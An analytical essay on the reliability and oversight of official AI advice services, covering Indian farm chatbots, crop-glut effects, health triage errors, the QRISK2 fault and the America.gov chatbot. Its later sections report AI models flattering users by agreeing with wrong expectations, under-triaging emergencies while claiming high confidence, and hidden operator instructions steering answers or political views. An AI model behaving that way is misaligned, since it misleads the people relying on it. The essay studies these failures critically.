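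No one appears to have published an accuracy evaluation of Bharat-VISTAAR, its state versions or Kisan e-Mitra. PIB and NITI Aayog have published counts of questions and farmers, but these do not show how often the answers are right.

The closest evidence comes from people who built related systems. In *Evolution of a farmer-facing chatbot*, Verma (2025) describes work on chatbots for the states of Uttar Pradesh and Odisha and reports that accuracy rose from just above 50 per cent to 95 per cent in six months. Verma does not say how many questions the team tested or what counted as accurate. When the chatbot found no match in its collection of trusted information, the underlying model answered anyway, so the 95 per cent could combine very reliable answers with much weaker ones.

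Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) built Krishi Sathi, an assistant for questions about grapes and onions. Their paper, *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering*, reports 97.53 per cent accuracy for it. A national service has to deal with many more crops, and with pests and soils that vary by district.

Vijayvargia and colleagues cite a 2017 study of India's government-run farm call centres, in which only 57 per cent of farmers said the advice had solved their problem. The share of calls that staff answered effectively ranged from 45.7 per cent in Gujarat to 93.9 per cent in Punjab. Bharat-VISTAAR could be much better than these call centres and still make many mistakes, but without a published test, neither farmers nor outside researchers can tell how well it performs.

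Such a test is feasible. IFPRI describes an Indian voice service whose developers wrote more than 5,000 questions and answers covering over 100 crops and used them to choose between models. The Indian government could publish results for each crop and language from a similar set.

### When correct advice fails because many follow it

Common response occurs when many people act on the same advice at once and their actions change the outcome the advice assumed. The Secretariat's *Bharat VISTAAR AI farming revolution or risky gamble* warns that farmers who all follow the same advice from India's new service could produce too much and crash prices.

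Suppose a region has one million farmers with one hectare each. Of these, 200,000 grow onions and the rest grow wheat. A hectare of wheat earns a profit of ₹60,000. A hectare of onions costs ₹100,000 to grow and produces 10,000 kg, which sells for ₹20 per kg, so the profit is ₹100,000. An assistant that advises one wheat farmer to switch to onions raises that farmer's profit by ₹40,000.

Now assume that the onion price falls by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the harvest, and that the wheat price stays the same. If k farmers switch, the profit from a hectare of onions becomes 100,000 − k rupees, so each additional farmer who follows the advice lowers every onion grower's profit by one rupee per hectare.

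| Farmers who follow the advice | Onion price per kg | Profit from onions | Profit from wheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ₹20 | ₹100,000 | ₹60,000 |
| 40,000 (4% of all farmers) | ₹16 | ₹60,000 | ₹60,000 |
| 100,000 (10% of all farmers) | ₹10 | ₹0 | ₹60,000 |

The advice stops being worth following once 4 per cent of all farmers have taken it. If 10 per cent take it, each of them ends up ₹60,000 worse off than if they had grown wheat, a total of ₹6 billion. The 200,000 farmers who were already growing onions, who may never have used the assistant, lose ₹100,000 each, or ₹20 billion in total. Much of this money goes to shoppers through cheaper onions, but farmers with loans still have to repay them.

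Every statement in the assistant's answer could be true. The price was ₹20 when the farmer asked, and onions were more profitable than wheat. The tests of Digital Green's models, KrishokChat, and KrishokTech all score one answer at a time, so this answer would receive full marks. The damage would appear only at harvest, too late to plant anything else.

Farmers often plant whatever sold well the year before, which caused gluts long before chatbots existed. Broadcast advice also predates chatbots. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, recalls *Krishi Darshan*, a weekly programme on the only television channel available in India in the 1980s. It gave millions of farmers the same advice, but most of it was too general to act on. An assistant that names a crop and a planting date is more useful, and therefore more likely to cause a common response.

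A single adviser also has an advantage over thousands of separate ones, because its operator can count how many farmers it has suggested onions to. No extension worker could do this. The assistant could stop suggesting onions when the total approached 40,000, but the government would then be deciding who gets the more profitable crop. The assistant could instead tell every farmer how many others had received the same suggestion and let each one decide. Either way, the operator would need a good estimate of how many farmers follow the suggestion.

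Not all farm advice has this problem. The right dose of fertiliser for one field does not depend on what the neighbours apply. Pesticide advice is a mixed case, because pests become resistant sooner when every farm in a district uses the same product. Singh and colleagues say that patterns of resistance can change within one to three years. A recommendation may therefore be correct when an operator tests it and fail later, partly because so many farmers followed it.

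### How many farmers act, and what they gain

The best evidence of how many people act on one official message comes from the monsoon forecasts that India's government texted to 38.8 million farmers in 2025. In surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, two of the 13 states covered, 31 to 52 per cent of farmers reported changing their planting decisions. According to India's Press Information Bureau, these farmers mainly changed how they prepared the land, when they sowed, and which crops and supplies they chose.

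If the same shares applied to everyone who received a text, between 12 and 20 million farmers would have changed their plans. The two states surveyed may not be typical, and some farmers may have exaggerated the effect to please the interviewer. But even a much lower figure would be a large response to a text message.

Crop advice can become wrong if too many farmers follow it, but a monsoon forecast cannot, because the rain arrives on the same day however many farmers expect it. The response rate still helps in judging the onion example. If 31 to 52 per cent of the farmers who received a suggestion to plant onions acted on it, reaching only 8 to 13 per cent of all farmers would be enough to eliminate the whole gain. Changing crops is a bigger step than moving a sowing date, so the true response would probably be smaller.

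People also act on chatbots' advice, though headline figures overstate how closely they follow it. According to IndiaAI, the research organisation IDinsight found that 60 per cent of FarmerChat's users had acted on its advice. For 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), interviewers who did not know what the chatbot had said phoned 450 Kenyan users and asked what they had done after their last question. About two-thirds had taken some action. When analysts compared the reported actions with the chatbot's recorded answers, only 49 per cent matched completely or partly.

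Many farmers do something other than what the chatbot recommended, which limits the harm from a shared error. But in the same survey, 87 per cent said they could not easily find a good alternative to the chatbot, and 79 per cent had passed its advice on to others in the previous month. Bad advice can therefore reach farmers who never used the chatbot and do not appear in its records. About half of those surveyed had been to a university or polytechnic, so farmers with less schooling may respond differently.

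None of these figures shows that farmers earned more. PIB reports that farmers changed their plans after the monsoon texts, but it gives no data on harvests or incomes, and a change such as delaying sowing may not help if the forecast is wrong. In Kenya, 78 per cent of users told 60 Decibels that their season had been much better because of the chatbot's advice. They could not know how the season would have gone without it, and the survey had no comparison group.

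There is some evidence that simpler digital advice can raise incomes. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues cite a Kenyan programme in which text-message reminders raised sugarcane yields by 8 per cent and revenue by US$54 per farmer. Vijayvargia and colleagues report that AI-based advice helped 7,000 chilli farmers in the Indian state of Telangana get higher yields and better prices while using less pesticide.

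The better prices in Telangana might not last if many more farmers received the advice. Seven thousand farmers are too few to flood a large market, but all the country's chilli growers could flood it if they followed the same advice. An ordinary trial, which gives advice to some farmers and withholds it from their neighbours, would miss this effect because both groups sell at the same price. To detect it, researchers would have to advise nearly everyone in some market areas and nobody in others, and include farmers who never used the assistant. Even this design would not work for a crop with a single national price, because a glut would lower incomes in the comparison areas too.

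## Rare grave errors behind a good average: evidence from health triage

Bad farm advice usually means a farmer loses part of a harvest, but bad health advice can kill. The people it endangers may be so few that they barely affect an adviser's average score. This matters most in triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage is telling someone who needs urgent care that they can wait. Over-triage is sending someone to urgent care who could safely have waited or stayed at home.

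### How a good average hides missed emergencies

Suppose a million people call a helpline in a year, and 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, have an emergency. A system that advises 98 per cent of callers correctly makes 20,000 errors, but its accuracy rate does not show how many of those errors are missed emergencies.

| System | Emergencies told to wait | Other callers sent to urgent care | Overall accuracy |
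|---|---|---|---|
| Misses half of all emergencies | 5,000 | 15,000 | 98% |
| Misses one emergency in 100 | 100 | 19,900 | 98% |
| Tells everybody to wait | 10,000 | 0 | 99% |

The most accurate system in the table is useless, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge a triage service. Evaluators need to know its sensitivity (the share of emergencies it recognises) and how many people it sends to urgent care needlessly.

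The same thing happens with real callers. In *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022) followed 40,261 adults in and around Yorkshire who rang the NHS 111 helpline during the first wave of the pandemic. The service told 24,335 of them to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment, and 98.7 per cent of that group neither died nor needed organ support in the next 30 days. But 1,200 of all the callers died or needed organ support in that time, and the service had given 310 of them, about a quarter, the same advice.

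If NHS 111 had told every caller to wait, it would have been right about 97 per cent of them. Its actual decisions matched the outcome for only 62 per cent, mostly because it arranged urgent help for about 15,000 people who did not go on to die or need organ support. Even so, few people would prefer a service that told everyone to wait. The 310 cases are not necessarily all mistakes, because only 56 per cent of the grave outcomes came within a week of the first call, and some of these callers may have been mildly ill when they rang.

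### What happens when everyone gets the same cautious advice

An operator can reduce under-triage by sending more people to hospital, but hospitals have limited room. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' triage advice, cites research linking crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes. Needless visits can therefore harm seriously ill patients.

NHS 111 triages more than 50,000 calls a day. If a change to its software raised the share of callers told to go to an emergency department by two percentage points, another 1,000 people a day would get that advice. About 690 of them would probably go, based on *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021), which found that 69 per cent of callers in Yorkshire and the Humber who were told to attend did so.

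A modest increase in arrivals can overwhelm a department that is already nearly full. Suppose it can treat 300 patients a day and normally receives 290. If arrivals rise by 10 per cent, to 319 a day, 133 people are waiting after a week unless some give up. Staff will still pick out the obvious emergencies, but a patient whose emergency looks mild has to wait longer.

If a whole country uses one triage model, a change in its threshold affects every hospital on the same day, whereas a single clinician who becomes more cautious sends in only a few extra patients. As with complaints about welfare advice, the more visible error is likely to get more attention. Managers notice crowding within hours, while a missed emergency may only appear days later in another hospital's records or on a death certificate.

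Even a cautious triage service misses some patients who later deteriorate. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* examined 12,653 callers with suspected Covid in Yorkshire. The ambulance service sent vehicles to 4,230 callers who neither went to hospital nor deteriorated. It did not send an emergency response to 2,000 other callers, and 70 of them died or needed organ support.

### NHS 111 and the rules its staff follow

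NHS 111 is the closest existing equivalent of a national triage assistant. Its call handlers follow a script from NHS Pathways, a program that uses fixed rules to turn callers' answers into a recommendation. About 24 per cent of callers go straight to emergency care and 15 per cent get advice on looking after themselves. Around half go to an urgent care provider, where a clinician typically calls them back for a second assessment.

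The second assessment uses different software, so a fault in the Pathways rules will not necessarily affect it. Sexton and colleagues' comparison of handlers and nurses showed how cautious the handlers were. Their earlier work found that clinicians raised the urgency of about 12 per cent of calls and lowered it for 74 per cent.

These second assessments also look better on average than they do for the sickest patients. Clinicians gave a non-urgent rating to 1,477 people who were admitted to hospital within a day. That is 1.5 per cent of all calls, but 18.6 per cent of admitted patients. Of the 3,003 people whom emergency departments rated as needing immediate or very urgent care, clinicians had told 493 they could wait more than six hours. Over a third of those calls were about children under five.

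The largest outcome dataset covers 3.6 million calls about adults between 2013 and 2017. NHS 111 told 2.77 million of these callers to look after themselves or to see a GP, pharmacist or similar service. Lewis and colleagues found that 289,748 of them went to an emergency department within 48 hours, and that hospitals admitted 106,207. Not all of these cases were errors, because some callers had been told to see a GP within an hour, and the "self-care" group includes people who hung up before getting advice. Others may have become worse after the call.

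Half of those who went to hospital after self-care advice arrived within about an hour of calling. Many had probably decided not to follow the advice, and that may have saved some of them. A chatbot that people trusted more than a call handler could therefore do more harm with the same error rate. It would also leave less evidence in a study like that of Lewis and colleagues, who could count only the people who went to hospital.

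Marincowitz and colleagues found signs that the triage of Covid callers gave too little weight to diabetes. People with diabetes made up 10.5 per cent of callers but 22.8 per cent of those who died or needed organ support. Calling again might not have corrected the error, because the second call would have gone through the same rules.

Repeated contact was a warning sign. Among patients who later became gravely ill, those who contacted the service three or more times had about four times the odds of having been told at first that they could wait. Marincowitz and colleagues passed this finding to the ambulance service that ran the helpline. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh would miss this sign unless its operator linked each user's conversations.

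### AI triage in the NHS App

England is now adding AI to this system. NHS England's summer 2026 announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, describes a tool in the NHS App that asks patients about their symptoms and adapts its questions to their answers. It then directs them to a GP, pharmacy, emergency department or community service, suggests self-care, or passes the details to a clinician. The tool is called My NHS GP, according to Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*. NHS England plans to offer it to more than 200,000 patients within a year and to every app user by April 2028.

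The case for the rollout rests on a trial at one GP practice in Sussex, after which 29 per cent fewer people were queuing on the phone and patient satisfaction held steady. Shorter queues help people who could not get through, but NHS England's announcement gives no figures for missed emergencies or needless hospital visits.

A trial at one practice with 23,000 patients could hardly have measured how often the tool misses emergencies. If each patient used the tool once and 1 per cent had an emergency, there would be 230 emergencies, and a tool that missed 2 per cent of them would miss four or five. The practice might not hear about any of these. Among 200,000 patients, the same tool would miss 40. The first year of the rollout is therefore the first real chance to measure the tool's safety, provided somebody links its advice to hospital and death records, as the studies of NHS 111 did.

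Patients will still be able to contact their GP in the usual ways, so My NHS GP is less of a bottleneck than a compulsory service would be. The University of Oxford is evaluating AI triage in the NHS, including in general practice and through the app, to recommend how the health service should design and monitor it.

### How chatbots handle emergencies

Tests of consumer chatbots give a rough idea of how a language model might triage patients. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on symptoms and how soon to see a clinician. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. For each version, the chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing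 a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department at once.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergencies, or 52 per cent. All 64 were versions of two medical problems, which limits how far the figure generalises. It under-triaged 28 of the 32 versions of a severe asthma attack, but only five of the 32 versions of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate check on stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the main artery, it made no such errors in 128 responses.

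The chatbot seemed to recognise textbook emergencies but fail when a patient was still fairly stable and likely to get worse. In one asthma case it identified a test result suggesting that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It also rated 65 per cent of the mildest cases as more urgent than they were, though it usually recommended a routine appointment for them and never an emergency department.

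Small details could switch off a safeguard. When a patient described suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health displayed a link to a crisis line in all 16 versions of the case. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal blood test results, which had no bearing on the danger, the link appeared in none. A safety check that used only the cases without test results would have missed this failure.

The 52 per cent figure also depends on the test format. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) objected that Ramaswamy and colleagues had forced the chatbot to choose a letter and forbidden it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro's team tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on one version of each emergency case.

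| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

All of the free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as less urgent than going to an emergency department immediately. Many free-text answers also included advice to go immediately if a certain sign appeared. That advice is safe only if the patient can check for the sign and does so. The disagreement means that the operator of a public service should test its assistant in the form patients will use.

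With the original wording, all eight errors involved the same case, an asthma attack described only by its symptoms. Each of the six models answered it twice, so at least four of them, from at least two companies, made the mistake. The average failure rate of 17 per cent across the emergencies combines a rate of 67 per cent on this case with zero on the rest.

Newer models still have this problem. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about lung conditions. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three under-triaged some patients, particularly in acute and high-risk cases.

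A model's stated confidence is little help in finding these errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and gave a high confidence rating each time. They gave that rating to 96 per cent of all cases, so an operator could not use it to decide which answers a nurse should check.

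### What patients leave out

Written test cases contain the facts a doctor would want to know, but real patients may leave those facts out or may not act on a good answer. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised study of how much this matters. The study gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do. Participants used one of three chatbots or, in the control group, any source they liked, such as a search engine.

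On their own, the models identified the right condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, according to Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. These users chose the right course of action less than 44 per cent of the time, no better than the control group, Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* attributes the gap to incomplete exchanges of information and users' difficulty in using the models' suggestions.

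The participants were imagining an illness, and people in real pain might explain their symptoms better or worse. The models, which 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026) lists as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, were also old by the time the results appeared. But they already had enough medical knowledge to identify almost every condition, so more medical knowledge alone would not close the gap. A newer model would have to get better at asking questions and giving advice that people can use.

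Hua and colleagues looked at the first of these skills in July 2026. They wrote four cases that each begin with a vague message. In one, a person who has been vomiting suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal that this person has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely, which suggests ketoacidosis. They sent the messages to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at the time.

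In nine of 12 first replies, the models gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medicines. A patient who stopped reading after the advice on fluids and bland food would never have mentioned taking insulin. The models were more careful when the first message was about chest pain, so they were most likely to give premature advice when the patient's description sounded harmless.

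Hua and colleagues then added a system prompt telling the models to ask the most important questions first, correct dangerous plans, choose a level of care and write a summary for a clinician. Premature advice fell from nine replies to none, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient in its first reply about illness or medicines, the decisive information in that case. The study had only four cases and no real patients, so it cannot show how often this would happen in practice.

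### Putting a clinician between the model and the patient

A model can also advise the clinician instead of the patient, as one does at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that Penda's earlier software used decision trees to remind staff what to do for some common conditions, but could not handle the variety of patients they saw. Penda then tried a language model and found some improvement in care when clinicians received its feedback.

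That early version still needed work. Penda wanted the tool, which it named AI Consult, to step in at important moments without producing so many warnings that staff began to ignore them. Excess warnings create the same problem as over-triage, except that they use up clinicians' attention instead of hospital beds.

Penda's clinicians can examine the patient, notice what the patient has not mentioned and reject the model's suggestion. A person at home with a chatbot has none of these protections. Evidence that a model helps clinicians is therefore only weak evidence that it could safely advise patients directly. A clinician is not a complete safeguard either, as a fault in British GP software showed.

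### QRISK2: a fault that lasted seven years

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. British GPs use it to help decide which patients to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. TPP, a software company, built a QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, its patient records software, which about 2,600 GP practices used.

GP records store diagnoses as codes, and the calculator used a different set of codes from SystmOne. TPP made errors when it matched the two sets, and some codes were missing, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). The calculator could therefore miss or misread part of a patient's history. The errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, and some dated from 2009.

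The formula was sound. Pulse's *In full*, which reprints NHS England's letter to practices, explains that GPs got the right score if they cleared the form and typed in the details by hand, or if they used the separate online version. A GP could have found the fault by entering one affected patient's details online and comparing the two scores, but the calculator was built into the records mainly to save doctors from typing.

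Most of the errors were small, which made them hard to notice. They mattered when they moved a patient across the treatment threshold, which was a 20 per cent risk until 2014 and 10 per cent afterwards. Someone with a true risk of 10.5 per cent and a recorded risk of 9.5 per cent might not have been offered a statin. Others may have taken one unnecessarily. The MHRA (2016), Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, judged the overall risk to patients to be low. That may be true of the average patient, but someone who missed treatment could still have had a stroke.

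TPP identified the fault in April 2016, but the official statements do not explain how. For some months before that, GPs had received pop-up warnings that the tool might be inaccurate, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. TPP sent practices their first lists of affected patients at the end of April, but did not disable the calculator until May, when the MHRA told it to. TPP had a corrected version by 9 June.

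Tracing the patients was fairly simple because their scores were in their medical records. TPP recalculated the scores and gave each practice lists of patients sorted into four groups. The most urgent group included people who were not taking statins and whose score had risen from below 20 per cent to above it. When patients had moved to a practice with different software, the NHS's data agency found them by their NHS numbers and sent the old and new scores to their current GP.

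Even so, nobody could fully reconstruct what should have happened. The new scores used each patient's current age and health, so a rise might reflect the passage of time as well as the error. Statins had lowered the cholesterol of patients already taking them, so doctors could not tell what their untreated scores would have been.

The lists also helped only if practices read them. Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reports NHS England's later warning that about half of the affected practices had not opened theirs. Under its *Enhanced service specification* (2017), NHS England then offered practices £6.50, funded by TPP, for each affected patient they reviewed. The deadline for starting any treatment these patients needed was 31 October 2017, 18 months after TPP had found the fault.

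A chatbot's errors would be harder to correct than the QRISK2 error. TPP could recalculate each patient's score from stored records, whereas the right advice for someone with stomach pain depends on symptoms that the person may never have typed. An anonymous conversation also has no NHS number to identify the patient. QRISK2 estimates risk over ten years, so many patients could still benefit from a corrected score months later. A patient with ketoacidosis whom a chatbot has told to rest and drink fluids would need a correction within hours.

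## Whose aims an official assistant serves

TPP's QRISK2 calculator produced wrong scores by mistake, and correcting the codes fixed it. An alignment failure is harder to correct, because a system can have all the facts it needs and still steer people away from their own goals. In an official assistant, the cause may be a tendency the model picked up in training, an instruction from the operator, or a change the supplier made without telling the operator.

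| Source of the wrong aim | Example | Who could notice | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tendency nobody chose | The model agrees with whatever a parent seems to expect | Anyone who asks the same question in a hopeful and a doubtful wording | A pattern across many answers, with no document behind it |
| The operator's instruction | The assistant never mentions a hardship payment unless the user names it | Staff who can read the system prompt, or outsiders who compare answers with official pages | The prompt, and its earlier versions if the operator keeps them |
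| The supplier's change | A new version of the model favours one side of a policy dispute | The supplier's staff, or an operator that repeats the same questions before and after each update | The supplier's training records, and a shift in answers on the date of the update |

### Flattery, hidden instructions and silent updates

Training that rewards pleasing answers can produce flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more than other people did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and rated them higher. An operator that judges its assistant by thumbs-up ratings could therefore miss the flattery or make it worse.

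A model that flatters users by agreeing with them can give opposite answers about the same benefit, depending on how the question is phrased. A parent who writes "we can still claim, can't we?" is told yes, while one who writes "I suppose we've lost it now?" is told the benefit is lost. Suppose 10,000 eligible parents ask, half of them in the doubtful form, and the model agrees with a user's wrong expectation 5 per cent of the time. It would wrongly discourage 250 parents, all of whom were already inclined to give up. A test that used only neutral wording would find none of these errors.

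An operator can harm users by instructing the assistant to leave information out. If the system prompt forbids any mention of hardship payments, an answer can still pass a fact-check, and only a reader who already knows about the payments can see that they are missing. The supplier is unlikely to object, because the instruction looks like a routine way to keep answers short.

The America.gov chatbot does something similar but harmless. Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that typing "play Minecraft" makes it recite the poem from the end of the video game, rewritten to turn the player into a "constituent". This was a deliberate joke, but outsiders could find it only by typing the right words. A special response tied to the name of a benefit or a court case could be just as hard to find.

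The operator is in its weakest position when the supplier changes the model. In May 2025 xAI admitted that someone had made an unauthorised change to the instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok had begun to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and users noticed the same day. A government that wrote its own instructions for Grok would have avoided this fault, because it lay in xAI's instructions. But a bias that a supplier trained into the model would carry over to the government's service, and the operator might not notice a slight bias for months.

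### How America.gov's answers changed

The America.gov case shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart from outside. The assistant's first answers, on 29 September 2026, contradicted President Trump on several subjects. Associated Press reporters received answers that widespread fraud had not changed the result of the 2020 election, that the Constitution bars a third term, and that recent warming comes largely from human emissions (ABC News, *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements*, 2026). In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026), the journalist Judd Legum reports that he asked about grocery prices, which Trump had said were well down, and that the assistant cited official statistics showing they had not fallen sharply.

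The refusals began while Trump was still speaking at the launch. An Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), describes further refusals on 30 September. Lotz compared the answers that colleagues got in different places.

| Date | Question | Response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Did fraud change the 2020 result? | No | ABC News |
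| 29 September, during the launch | The 2020 election, and Trump's impeachments and criminal conviction | Declines "political questions" | ABC News |
| 29 September, afternoon | Have grocery prices fallen? (answered that morning) | Declines | Legum |
| 29 September, evening | Similar questions | Answers again | Legum |
| 30 September, about 9:15 am | Who won in 2020? | Declines to some users, tells others that Biden won | Lotz |
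| 30 September | Was there widespread fraud in 2020? | Declines to give "analysis of past elections" | The Straits Times |
| 30 September | Was inflation under Biden the worst ever? | No | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, late afternoon | Who won in 2020? | Biden | Lotz |

The White House did not explain the refusals. Its comment came on the first day, after CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale asked about answers that contradicted Trump, according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). The White House promised that the site would "continue to be updated" to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources", but did not say whether anyone had changed the site's instructions. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) reports that Dale concluded the administration appeared to have changed the chatbot.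 AFP said the cause was unclear.

David Nesting, a former technology official at the government's personnel agency, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question about an election may fall near the line between fact and political commentary, so a model sometimes refuses it and sometimes answers it. Gemini and Grok may also draw that line differently. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so users may see an old response after the system has changed.

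These explanations account better for the differences between users than for the timing. Stored answers could have delayed the effects of a change, but a refusal stored on Tuesday afternoon would have expired long before Wednesday morning. Chance alone would have produced some refusals from the start, but reporters first got answers and then refusals, on subjects as different as impeachment and grocery prices. A new instruction or guardrail is the most likely cause, although the evidence is a few dozen questions at most, and nobody repeated one question often enough to measure how the refusal rate changed.

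Even if someone did add an instruction, its purpose is uncertain. An official who wanted to protect the president would presumably have blocked the question about inflation too. The refusals could also come from a hurried attempt to keep the assistant off politics altogether, using a crude filter that also blocked questions about food prices. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the cause could be probability or guardrails that favour the president's views. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, did not immediately answer questions about the guardrails, and the chatbot declined to disclose its instructions.

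### When the official page is wrong

While the America.gov assistant was answering questions, it contradicted the president because federal agencies had published figures that contradicted him. An early analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, quoted in The Straits Times, found that government records generally supported the assistant's answers. The assistant was therefore about as independent as the agencies that kept those records.

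Health is the harder test because the agencies' own pages are in dispute. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) describes putting 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects to the site the day after it opened. Gounder, a doctor and CBS News medical correspondent, found that it got some things right and others wrong. Thirty-seven questions on contested subjects are no basis for an error rate for health advice in general, but individual errors can be traced through the pages the site cites. The agency is responsible if the cited page contains the false statement; otherwise the fault lies in retrieval or the model.

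The site's health answers cite agencies that report to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Kennedy has long opposed vaccines. *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) found that he made false, misleading or baseless claims on several subjects, including what research shows about autism and vaccination.

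Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported in November that the CDC had changed a page on its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism. The new text was still there in July 2026, when Pezzulo quoted it in *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety* (2026). The text calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" because studies have not ruled out the possibility for infant vaccines. Pezzulo objects that no study could meet that standard, because research can show that an effect is very unlikely but can't prove that it never happens.

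Suppose a parent asks an official assistant whether vaccines cause autism. The assistant retrieves the CDC page because it is the closest match to the question. The system prompt restricts the model to official sources, so it answers that a link has not been ruled out. This answer matches its source and includes a working URL, so it would get a perfect score on a test that compared answers with their sources.

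The model probably learned from its training data that large studies have found no such link. But operators tell models to ignore what they learned in training, to keep them from inventing rules about benefits, and this instruction also stops them from correcting errors on official pages. An operator that let the model overrule those pages would have to trust the supplier's training over its own departments, on tax as well as on vaccines.

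The assistant can still give a sound answer when it draws on a sound page from the same agency. Legum found that America.gov rejected Trump's claim that the United States required 72 "jabs" for children. It explained that the CDC gives guidance to clinicians and that combination vaccines cover several diseases with fewer injections. Users can't tell from the tone or layout of these answers whether the underlying page was written by scientists or rewritten by a minister's appointees.

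On the day America.gov opened, Kennedy said that AI could give patients "a second opinion" better informed than any doctor in the country. A patient who uses the official assistant would get that second opinion from Kennedy's own department. Anyone can save a copy of a page and compare it with the next version, but a change to the assistant's system prompt would not show up in the pages.

### Who should decide what the assistant says

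Governments have always decided what their own leaflets, websites and press officers say, which is the first argument for letting them control an official assistant. Another is that voters can remove a government that misinforms them, but not a supplier such as Google or xAI. If the government doesn't decide how the assistant treats a disputed subject, that will depend on how the supplier trained it. The government also has to be able to correct errors quickly, without asking outsiders for permission.

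There is a good argument for refusing political questions too. America.gov opened five weeks before the midterm elections of November 2026. Many people who enjoyed seeing it contradict a Republican president would object if a later administration used public money to run a chatbot that rebutted its opponents' speeches. In many countries, civil servants must stay out of party politics, and an official assistant could reasonably follow the same rule.

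Election results and grocery prices are matters of official record. A neutral rule would let the assistant give such facts and decline to say who deserved to win or whose economic policy was better. It would also apply equally to both parties. An outsider could test this by asking who won in 2012 and 2016, or whether the House impeached Bill Clinton. The rule would not be neutral if the assistant answered those questions but refused the same questions about 2020 and Donald Trump.

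The case against operator control is that changing the assistant's answers takes little effort and few people see the change. To remove an inconvenient fact from 29,000 official sources, a government would need the help of many officials, some of whom would object or talk to the press. It can get nearly the same effect by adding one line to a system prompt. Everyone who asks then gets the changed answer, with no press release to dispute or deleted page to find in an archive.

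Integration will make that one line more powerful. Stan reports that Trump's executive order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing, the military and the intelligence agencies. A politically motivated instruction could then affect how the assistant describes a health plan or a student loan to people who are about to apply for it. The case against operator control is strongest when the instruction is secret, because voters can hold an elected government accountable for an instruction only if they know about it.

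### How far chatbots shift opinions

An instruction that changes an assistant's answers matters more if those answers change people's minds. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to form views on unfamiliar political subjects and to divide a city's budget between services such as education and public safety. Participants discussed these tasks with a chatbot. For some of them, a hidden instruction made the chatbot lean left or right. On average, these participants moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own party.

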